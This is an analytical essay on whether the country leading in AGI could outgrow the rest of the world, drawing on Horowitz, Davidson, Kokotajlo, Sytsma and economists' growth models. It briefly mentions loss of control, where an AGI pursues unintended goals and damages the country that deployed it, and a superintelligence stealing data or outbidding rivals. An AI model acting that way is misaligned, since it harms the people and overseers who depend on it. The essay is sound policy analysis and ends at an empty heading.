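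The aircraft carrier shows how an inventor can fall behind. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, recounts that the British navy invented it in 1918 but was so good at fighting with battleships that it used the carrier's planes mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could strike on its own, and their version transformed naval warfare.

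Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory holds that how fast a military innovation spreads, and who gains from it, depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an organisation has to change to use it. A high price favours rich states, but a need for deep reorganisation can hurt them because it threatens the officers and units that made them strong. In the mid-nineteenth century every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, and the Prussian army gained most because it was first to work out how to combine them.

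Commercial demand for a technology can also shorten a military lead in it. Railways spread quickly because merchants wanted them, so no army kept an advantage in railways for long. Stealth aircraft have no civilian market, cost a great deal and are hard to copy, so a lead in them lasts longer. Horowitz thought many countries would catch up quickly if military AI grew out of civilian products, but the leaders would keep their advantage if it depended on secret military research or on computing power that few could afford.

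Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular task. Since 2018, training a frontier model has become far too expensive for most states, which favours the United States and China. Horowitz's argument about organisations has held up better. He noted that the American military readily took up software for analysing drone video, which threatened nobody's career, but declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still finds similar obstacles, including entrenched culture, slow bureaucracy and a degraded industrial base. It reports that AI-assisted airstrikes in Iran have not changed the way America fights.

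### Five ways AGI could change a state's power

Stokes applies a similar idea to AGI, which a state would still have to convert into power. Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over information, military capability, loss of control, and political effects. Each could fail to help the leader, or hurt it.

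Growth is the most familiar. AGI could let a country produce more with the same number of people, and a richer state can buy more of everything else. This would fail if AGI cost more to run than the workers it replaced, or if the tasks it could not do held up the rest. The benefits might also go abroad. Britain sold textile machinery and steam engines to the countries that later competed with it, and an AGI company would have strong commercial reasons to sell to foreigners as well. (Whether growth alone could put one country ahead of all the others combined is a matter for formal models, such as Davidson's in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*.)

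Owning the AI systems people consult could bring influence over information. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) finds that these systems are becoming gatekeepers that select, rank and rephrase news, often hiding its source. A government that controlled the most popular system could tilt what foreigners read about a war or an election. But it would have to control the company that ran the system and avoid getting caught. Other governments can block a foreign service, as China already does with many American ones, and users who suspect propaganda can switch to a competitor.

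Military capability could fail for the reasons Horowitz gives, or because the rival gets the same weapon. Machine guns helped an army to attack when only one side had them, but in the First World War, when both sides had them along with barbed wire, they helped to produce a stalemate. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon doubts that AGI would free even a much stronger state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Forecasts of military breakthroughs also deserve some scepticism. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Lin (2026) traces part of the optimism in American weapons buying to programme managers who oversell their projects to win funding.

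Loss of control works differently because it mostly destroys power. An AGI that pursued unintended goals could do serious damage, and the country that had connected it to the most factories, banks and weapons would be the most exposed. In that case, building AGI first would be a disadvantage. The ranking of states would not change, though, if the damage crossed borders and hit everyone about equally, or if the leader contained it.

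Political effects are the hardest to predict. Mass unemployment could turn voters against the government or against foreign commitments, and Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society. But unrest need not stop a country from rising. English textile workers smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and Britain went on to become the leading industrial power. Few of those workers, though, could vote against the government.

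### What if AGI could do the work of adoption?

Everything so far assumes that people do the work of adopting a new technology. Electricity spread slowly for that reason. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took until 1919 to reach about half. As the economic historian Paul David explained, owners at first replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged. The big gains came once engineers had learned to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the whole factory.

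Unlike a steam engine or a dynamo, AGI could train the workers and redesign the workplaces needed to put it to use. It could study a company's records, write the software, retrain the staff and run the new process. Where managers refused to change, it could help someone start a competing company. A country could then increase its supply of competent engineers, the scarce resource in Ding's account, by adding computing power. On current figures, the United States would have about seven times as much computing power as China. The leader in invention would become the leader in adoption more or less automatically, and the leading-sector forecast would come true because AGI could do work that the technologies in Ding's historical cases could not.

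Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the argument further in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that once AI solves robotics, physical labour will be automated too, growth could reach tens of percent a year, and the leaders' GDP would dwarf everyone else's within a decade at most. If that happened, a four-year monopoly would be worth far more than the one that began in 1945.

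The main reply is that only part of adoption is intellectual work. Suppose adoption would take *T* years without AGI, and AGI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor of *k*. If the steps follow one another, the new total is *T* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*). If adoption would otherwise take 40 years, roughly the pace of electrification, and AGI does its part 100 times faster, adoption takes about 8 years if that part is 80 percent of the work and about 20 if it is half. Making AGI ten times faster again barely changes either figure, because most of the remaining time goes to pouring concrete, building transformers, waiting for test results and getting permission.

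Even if the reply is right, eight years would still be far shorter than the old timescale of several decades. The remaining fraction is also not fixed, since robots could eventually build power stations and more robots. But existing factories would have to make the first large generation of robots, and China has more factories and more electricity than the United States. Physical limits would therefore slow an American leader more than a Chinese one. These limits matter least in work such as law, finance and software, where a company needs little new equipment beyond access to a data centre. Such services are a large part of the American economy.

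Institutions could slow adoption even there. An AGI might diagnose patients better than any doctor and still need a regulator's approval, an insurer willing to cover it and a hospital willing to take the blame for mistakes. Armies have a similar problem because somebody has to be responsible for the decision to fire. RAND treats AI capabilities and real-world deployment as separate requirements for a lasting economic lead.

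Unlike a shortage of transformers, many of these rules would disappear if a government wanted AGI badly enough. The Carnegie Endowment expects that a total war with a rival such as China would reduce most, but not all, of the barriers to military AI. A follower that felt threatened might therefore adopt AGI much faster than a leader that felt safe.

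## Could the country that leads in AI outgrow the rest of the world?

Britain led the Industrial Revolution but never produced more than about a tenth of the world's output. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers how the country that leads in AI might come to produce more than 99 percent. That would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, and the country could gain it without attacking anyone. Davidson calls his argument speculative, and he deals only with the economics, not with whether rivals would use force to stop the leader.

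### How a lead could widen

Growth has been roughly exponential in recent history. If two economies both grow at 3 percent a year, one that starts eight times the size of the other stays eight times the size.

AGI could change this by letting a country turn output into labour. If AI and robots could do all mental and physical work, a country could use its output to build more chips and robots, which would produce more output to build still more. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger.

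Davidson illustrates this with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. It describes an economy whose growth rate at any moment is *k* times its output, so an economy that is 50 percent larger also grows 50 percent faster. Suppose that the world consists of two blocs that neither trade with nor copy from each other, one producing 60 units and the other 40. If the larger bloc starts out growing at 3 percent a year, the smaller one starts at 2 percent, and they develop like this:

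| Years | *kt* | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.010 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 0.015 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 0.0165 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The larger bloc gains 9 percentage points in the first 20 years and 29 in the next 13. Four months later, the formula gives it infinite output, so the formula must stop being accurate before then.

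The smaller bloc follows the same path as the larger one, about 17 years behind. That delay stays the same, but the relative gap in size widens as growth speeds up. In Davidson's example, the leader's economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3 percent growth. If both economies later doubled every two years, the leader would be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. A country can therefore outgrow the world only if its lead lasts for several doublings. Most of the dispute over Davidson's argument is about how fast economies could double or how long a lead could last.

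### Trade and self-sufficiency

Because countries trade, trading blocs grow in this way rather than single countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If every country had AGI and the United States cut itself off, the rest could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Such a country could manage without the others, so it could insist on terms of trade that preserved its lead. A smaller one would struggle to pass that threshold through trade, because the others would have little reason to accept terms that shrank their share.

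The threshold is half of world output only if everyone has equally good technology. If better technology made the leader's *k* three times as large as everyone else's, just over a quarter would be enough. But the leader would have to keep that technology to itself.

Davidson thinks AGI could plausibly raise the United States' share of world output above half. By the estimates he uses, Britain's share rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's, and if it grew eightfold relative to the rest, the United States would produce about 70 percent of the world total. The same calculation gives China two thirds. This only illustrates the scale of the change, since Britain's rise took four centuries and other countries were copying its machines long before 1900. The American figure also falls to 58 percent if output is measured at purchasing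 power parity, because the United States then starts from a smaller share.

A group of allies might not need AGI to pass half. Davidson adds up the United States (25 percent), the European Union (15), Japan (4), Britain (3), Canada (2) and Australia (1.5) and gets just over 50 percent. Without Australia, the bloc would fall below half.

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover ASML's methods. Davidson replies that the leader could withstand the large losses isolation would bring. If a leader with more than half of world output stopped trading, and output fell by two thirds everywhere, the leader would still have more than half. With economies doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually,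 without its output ever falling.

That reply depends on both sides losing about the same share of their output. If a leader producing 60 units lost two thirds of its output while the others, producing 40, lost only one third, the leader would be left with 20 units and the others with about 27. The United States could end up in that position because it gets its best chips from Taiwan.

### Copying, and where the factories would be

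Davidson finds the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology the most convincing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technology that already existed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson thinks OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Rivals can also buy access to a model and train their own on its output, or buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

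To stop this, a government would have to forbid its own companies many profitable sales. That would make American output lower than it could have been, but raise the American share of world output. A company has no reason to want this, because it keeps the money from a sale, while a shorter lead hurts the whole country. Many Americans would also object to shutting out other democracies and making everyone poorer, themselves included. Davidson can imagine a small group imposing such a ban after a coup, with obedient AI systems running the government. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on AI chips into a wider effort to outgrow authoritarian states.

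Even with a big American lead in AGI, Davidson expects most manufacturing to happen abroad. AGI would make mental work abundant, but mental work is most valuable when combined with manual workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI system might teach workers in a German factory to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too, so the new industry would stay spread around the world. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains, whereas a single AI company could charge monopoly prices. Washington could ban American companies from selling AI services to foreign factories, but the companies would lose a lot of revenue and might lose their customers to Chinese competitors.

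American investors might eventually buy the German factories, in which case much of the profit would flow back to the United States. But the output would still count towards German GDP, and Germany could tax it. In a crisis, the German government could also take control of the robots.

### Would a bloc hold together?

A bloc that outgrew everyone else would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer that no bloc try to outgrow the rest in the first place.

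Davidson's best replies are that a shared ideology such as democracy could keep a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop part of it from breaking away. Members might also accept the risk, or use AI to make promises they could not break. But by his own figures, the United States would have almost exactly half of the allied bloc's output from the start, and more once AGI had raised its share. It could then outgrow its allies, who would want firm guarantees that it wouldn't. Ikenberry's theory suggests that a leader can win their consent only by giving such guarantees.

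Davidson tentatively concludes that whichever country leads in AI, the United States or China, could probably outgrow all other countries combined, but only with "a concerted and well-coordinated effort" to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether the leader would make that effort.

If the United States shut other countries out to outgrow them, it would gain strength but give up the open markets and shared rules through which it has led as a hegemon. For some time at least, it would be far stronger than any other state but have few willing followers.

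### Would a head start of a few months be enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks Davidson overrates copying. In a public exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo argued that even a small country could outgrow the world if it entered an intelligence explosion some months ahead and nobody attacked or blockaded it. If its technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still need about as long as ever to reverse-engineer a new product and set up production, and by then the product would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems would do the research and no human employee would know the secrets.

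Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too, bought from American companies or supplied by Chinese ones. He saw no reason for AI to speed up copying less than invention, since a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind the best would be hopelessly uncompetitive during an intelligence explosion. He looked at the *AI 2027* scenario and roughly estimated a hundredfold gap in research speed.

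Davidson grants that copying might then be too slow. But he expects the gains from better software to run out eventually, while companies keep building robots and factories for years. That would give followers time to catch up in AI. Kokotajlo expects the software and industrial booms to overlap, so the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful output by the time the others had comparable AI.

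Kokotajlo's example was Israel, which produces about half a percent of world output. Israel would have to grow about 200-fold to match everyone else combined, which takes between seven and eight doublings. To do that in six months, it would have to double every three to four weeks, even if other countries did not grow. Kokotajlo conceded that the United States would catch up quickly if it had more than ten times Israel's computing power, so he had to assume the six-month lead without explaining how Israel could keep it.

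Davidson has estimated that physical capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment, would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, a six-month lead would make the leader's economy only 1.4 times as large as that of an otherwise identical follower. He now thinks the doubling time at the end of the software boom is more relevant, and that it could be much shorter. Kokotajlo thinks there is a 5 to 50 percent chance that superintelligent systems could develop self-replicating nanotechnology in under three months. If they could, a lead of months might well be enough to outgrow the rest of the world.

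The two also disagree about how much existing companies could delay the leader. ASML could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and sell to the follower. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligence would get around this by buying the company, stealing its data or outbidding it for parts, while Davidson thinks replacing ASML's factories would take many months in any case. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* argues that chip production would not be the bottleneck, because chips need only a modest share of the physical capital. But that analysis assumes an economy already arranged for rapid growth, and a country only months ahead would have to start with its existing factories.

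Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose a company with a monopoly on frontier AI acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before a competitor caught up. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson thinks this is plausible but unlikely, partly because the company's own government would have strong reasons to step in.

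### Unclaimed resources in space

A country could also get ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country could collect the rest, and had enough raw materials to use it, its output might grow up to a billionfold.

Resources in space seem unlikely to make one country dominant. If countries took these resources in proportion to the size of their economies, a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the solar system. To get a larger share, it would need a winner-takes-all advantage, such as being the first to send self-copying machines to the best sites. Other countries would try to prevent this unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their sovereignty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but no one can enforce it against a much stronger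 state.

Space resources could more easily make an existing lead permanent. Suppose a country reached 90 percent of world output through better technology. It would eventually run out of things to invent, and other countries would catch up. If it had taken 90 percent of the solar system's resources by then, the others could match its technology but never its output. In Gilpin's theory, hegemonies end partly because other states grow faster, and a permanent lead in resources would remove that cause.

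### Why most economists doubt that growth will explode

All of this assumes a dramatic acceleration in growth, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect one. AI's effect on growth has been small so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6 percent. Furman thinks that AI has also begun to raise productivity, but only slightly.

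Growth forecasts are modest too. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected annual American growth of 2.5 percent. The economists expected only 3.5 percent by 2050 even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so rapid progress in AI will not by itself settle how much the economy will grow.

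The economists' main reason is that some tasks limit how much the others can add to output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which every task is essential. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and assume that mental work accounts for a third of GDP. Machines that were infinitely good at mental work would then raise output by less than 20 percent. However, the result is sensitive to σ. Output would rise by 50 percent if σ were 0.5, and would more than triple if it were 0.75.

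In Jones and Tonetti's model, where automation spreads and speeds up research, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) similarly concludes that growth can accelerate only once machines do the vast majority of the tasks that limit it, which delays the large gains.

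In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) are "extremely bullish" on AI but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 or 5 percent is more reasonable. Explosive growth would require companies to automate the whole economy quickly and AI to take over research. Consumers would have to keep spending on what machines produce, rather than shifting to things that still need people or scarce materials. Explosive growth would also require enough buyers and investment, and no cyberattacks that destroyed much of the gain. Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

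Some economists take explosive growth seriously. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one industry makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops are strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Limiting tasks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough, but Moll and Imas doubt that it will.

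Anton Korinek, one of that paper's authors, and Charles Jones, who stresses the limiting tasks, wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) with colleagues for Anthropic's research institute. They set out three possibilities for the years to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that growth doubles if AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, and reaches 15 percent a year only if AI outperforms people at nearly all of it.

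Whether a country could realistically outgrow the world depends on these differences. Suppose that other countries gained nothing from AI and together grew at 3 percent a year. If the United States grew at 4.5 percent, it would need about 75 years to go from a quarter of world output to half. RAND estimates that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth. Added to a normal 2 percent, that would cut the time to about 40 years. At 15 percent growth it would take about ten years, during which American companies would have strong incentives to sell their AI abroad.

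## When does a head start widen instead of fading?

Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the rest depends on a lead that lasts for several doublings of the economy. Past leads in technology have tended to fade because other countries copied the leader and invested in the same industries. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, built a model to find the conditions under which a lead in AGI would widen instead.

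In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) distinguishes a decisive economic advantage from an ordinary first-mover advantage, which lasts for a limited time. A country has a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening its lead, so that the follower can't realistically restore the balance in time to matter. A country only 5 percent ahead might have this advantage, while one twice as rich as its rival does not if the gap is closing.

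A decisive economic advantage also falls short of Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because being much richer than a rival does not by itself let a country force the rival to do anything.

### Four gaps between two blocs

The model has a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or a group of allies. Four gaps separate them: technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much of the economy's work AI does), hardware (the chips, data centres and power that run it) and capital (all other productive equipment). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

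The income gap follows from the others:

Δ*y* = *α*Δ*κ* + (1 − *α*)(Δ*x* + Δ*z*)

Here Δ*y* is the gap in income per head, Δ*κ* the gap in capital per head, Δ*x* the technology gap and Δ*z* the deployment gap. Capital's share of income is *α*, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose the leader's technology is 50 percent better, wider deployment gives it 50 percent more effective labour, and both blocs have the same capital per head. The leader's income per head is then about 1.8 times the follower's. If investors then build up the leader's capital in line with its productivity, the ratio rises to 2.25. Sytsma runs one version of the model in which capital adjusts at once and another in which it adjusts over years.

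Three equations give the yearly change in the gaps, with Δ*h* for the hardware gap:

- Change in technology gap = *φ* + *λx*Δ*x* + *β* × min(Δ*z*, Δ*h*)
- Change in deployment gap = *ξ* + *ρ*Δ*x* + *λz*Δ*z* − *τ* × max(Δ*z* − Δ*h*, 0)
- Change in hardware gap = *ψ* + *μ*Δ*y* + *λh*Δ*h*

The "min" is there because developers learn only from AI systems they have the hardware to run. The "max" slows deployment only when the leader's deployment lead exceeds its hardware lead.

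| Symbol | Meaning | Sytsma's range |
|---|---|---|
| *φ*, *ξ*, *ψ* | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| *λx* | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *λz* | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *λh* | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| *β* | How much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
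| *ρ* | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| *μ* | How much a lead in income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| *τ* | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A negative *λ* means a gap tends to close. At −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. Sytsma based the range for deployment on the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent of users. He based the range for hardware on how long companies take to build chip factories and data centres. The range for *μ* corresponds to investing 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP in AI infrastructure each year. He had no evidence for *β* and *ρ*, so he let them range from no effect to a dominant one.

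### Three ways for a lead to feed itself

Once the head start is over, *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* fade to zero and only the feedback terms remain. The length of the head start therefore doesn't affect whether the feedback is strong enough to widen a gap, only how wide the gaps are when only those terms remain.

In an intelligence explosion, the technology gap adds to its own growth, so *λx* is positive. If *λx* were 0.5 and nothing else mattered, AI that started out 20 percent better than the follower's would be a hundred times better in about six and a half years. Growth is this fast because the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs' technology levels. Each time the gap doubles, the ratio squares, going from 2 to 4, then to 16 and 256.

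A lead can also widen through use. A country that deploys AI widely gathers data and experience that improve its models, and companies then find more uses for the better models. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. If hardware is plentiful and *λx* is negative, the gaps widen when *βρ* > *λxλz*. The left side measures how strongly technology and deployment reinforce each other, and the right side measures how quickly both gaps would otherwise close. The gaps can widen even while the follower copies the leader's technology.

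As deployment grows, chips and power tend to run short. The shortage slows the leader but can also protect its lead. The leader earns more, spends some of the extra income on data centres, runs more AI in them, learns from the experience and earns more again. The follower has less to spend and builds more slowly. If capital adjusts at once, the income gap becomes Δ*x* + Δ*h*, and the equations for technology and hardware reduce to:

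- Change in technology gap = *λx*Δ*x* + *β*Δ*h*
- Change in hardware gap = *μ*Δ*x* + (*λh* + *μ*)Δ*h*

These gaps widen if *βμ* > *λx*(*λh* + *μ*). On the left is the strength of the loop from income to hardware to technology. On the right is the tendency of the two gaps to close, which reinvestment weakens because extra hardware raises income and so pays for more hardware. (Convergence also requires *λx* + *λh* + *μ* to be negative, as it is in all the cases below.)

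Sytsma describes several illustrative cases, three of which have a negative *λx*. The last column gives the long-run pace that follows from the equations.

| Case | *β* | *μ* | *λx* and *λh* | *βμ* | *λx*(*λh* + *μ*) | What happens to the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Halve about every 3 years |
| Stable gap | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.010 | 0.015 | Halve about every 32 years |
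| Development flywheel | 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | Double about every 4.5 years |

In the scaling wall case, the leader learns little from deployment and the follower catches up quickly. In the development flywheel case, the follower still catches up fairly fast in technology, deployment and income taken separately, but the links between the three are strong enough to outweigh this and widen the lead.

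The stable gap converges so slowly that the leader would still be well ahead after 20 years. A small increase in *μ*, from 0.05 to 0.065, would make the gaps widen instead. In Sytsma's scaling, that means putting about 6.5 percent of GDP into AI infrastructure instead of 5. The convergence also depends on the hardware shortage. If hardware were plentiful, the relevant comparison would be between *βρ* (0.08) and *λxλz* (0.0225), and the gaps would widen until hardware ran short again.

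Slow capital accumulation mostly changes the timing. When hardware is plentiful, it delays the effect of better technology on income but cannot turn a widening gap into a closing one. The test for whether the gap widens is more complicated when hardware is short, because income also depends on capital the leader built up earlier.

### What 4,000 simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years in each run and drawing the uncertain values at random from the ranges in the table. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. Sytsma defined extreme dominance as a hundredfold income gap. To open that gap from parity in 20 years, the leader's economy has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

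Depending on the head start and the speed of capital, 39 to 62 percent of runs reached a hundredfold gap, and 20 to 24 percent converged. A longer head start hardly changed the share that converged, as the equations imply, but it made extreme gaps more common. With fast capital, 46 percent of runs reached a hundredfold gap after a three-month head start and 62 percent after a two-year one.

In the remaining runs, roughly 28 percent, the feedback was strong enough to widen the lead, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. These runs count as decisive economic advantages by Sytsma's stability test, but that label seems too strong, since two decades is a long time in politics and a follower that close could still change its policies. The simulations mostly produced either an enormous lead or a modest one.

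Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, had a positive *λx* and so included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and only 2 through the flywheel alone. The flywheel rarely worked alone because deployment soon outgrew the available hardware, and reinvestment then became the main driver. The 96 percent may overstate the role of explosions, since Sytsma put every run with a positive *λx* in that group, even if deployment and reinvestment also helped widen the gap.

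A shorter essay by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. Some explosions took only three years.

### How much depends on one assumption?

Sytsma drew *λx* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values make up five eighths of that range, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs were set up from the start with a technology gap that reinforces itself. The share of runs that ended in dominance reflects these assumptions and is not an estimate of how likely dominance is.

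Readers with other views about *λx* can reweight the results. About 78 percent of the runs with an intelligence explosion reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 percent of those without one. If an intelligence explosion of this kind had a one in ten chance, the overall chance of a hundredfold gap would be about 13 percent. At nine in ten, it would be about 70 percent. These figures still assume all of Sytsma's other ranges.

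The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research could make software progress about four times as fast. He assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI and that the follower copies all but a quarter of the leader's extra progress. If the follower copied all but a tenth, the limit would be about 0.21, and about two in five draws would be positive instead of five in eight.

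The model also applies the estimate incorrectly. The estimate is a difference in growth rates, which would add about 0.5 to the technology gap every year, but a *λx* of 0.5 adds half of the existing gap. Once the leader's AI is more than about 2.7 times as good as the follower's, the model widens the gap faster than the estimate supports, and by a growing margin, which exaggerates the most extreme runs.

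There is still little evidence on whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms would have to speed up the discovery of further improvements by more than 1 percent. That effect depends partly on whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder, and partly on better algorithms producing AI that is more helpful in research.

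Cunningham and colleagues apply the test using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the feedback to sustain an acceleration, a one-point rise in the score would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect has been about 9 percent since coding agents came out, which is still too low, though they think it has been rising.

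*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. It cites estimates of the "returns to research effort" in three areas of AI. A value above 1 means growth in the AI workforce outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If those values held and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent this.

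These findings are compatible, because one describes research now and the other describes research without people. But neither measures *λx*, which depends on the gap between two blocs. Copying lowers *λx*. If copying alone closed 15 percent of the technology gap each year, the leader's self-reinforcement would have to add more than 15 percent a year to make *λx* positive. The 15 percent figure is a central assumption in studies of how quickly research loses its value. AI progress could accelerate everywhere without widening the gap if the follower could copy fast enough.

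### Does a lead in computing power keep its value?

Sytsma's model places no ceiling on the quality of AI, so better technology always adds to income. How realistic that is depends on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with one whose spending stays flat. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The developer with flat spending eventually catches up on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. If the measure has no limit, that developer catches up only if performance rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

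Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch. As models improve, this engineer gains less and less from having the best one, because no model can be more than 100 percent accurate. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, and always gains from a better model. A country with weaker AI could therefore match the leader in routine office work while falling ever further behind in research or weapons design, so the income gap might stay small while the military gap grew.

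Even where there is no ceiling, extra computing power can improve performance only a little. By a standard rule for training language models, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much computing power. Nine times as much would cut errors by only about 30 percent.

According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), the United States has roughly nine times as much computing power for AI as China, but its lead in research is only a few months. The hardware lead is already larger than the head start alone could produce in Sytsma's model, where a head start at full strength for two years gives the leader only about seven times as much hardware.

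In Sytsma's model, hardware improves technology only by allowing more deployment. Parrack also describes a direct effect on research, since more computing power lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally good. Adding this effect to the model would make widening gaps more likely, so not all of the model's simplifications exaggerate the danger.

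China, too, could pull ahead through reinvestment. Sytsma's essay suggests that China's capacity to deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale could give it an advantage that does not depend on having the best models. China would benefit from its lead in electricity, but it would start far behind in AI chips, and its companies would have trouble buying enough of them.

### Could the follower stop it?

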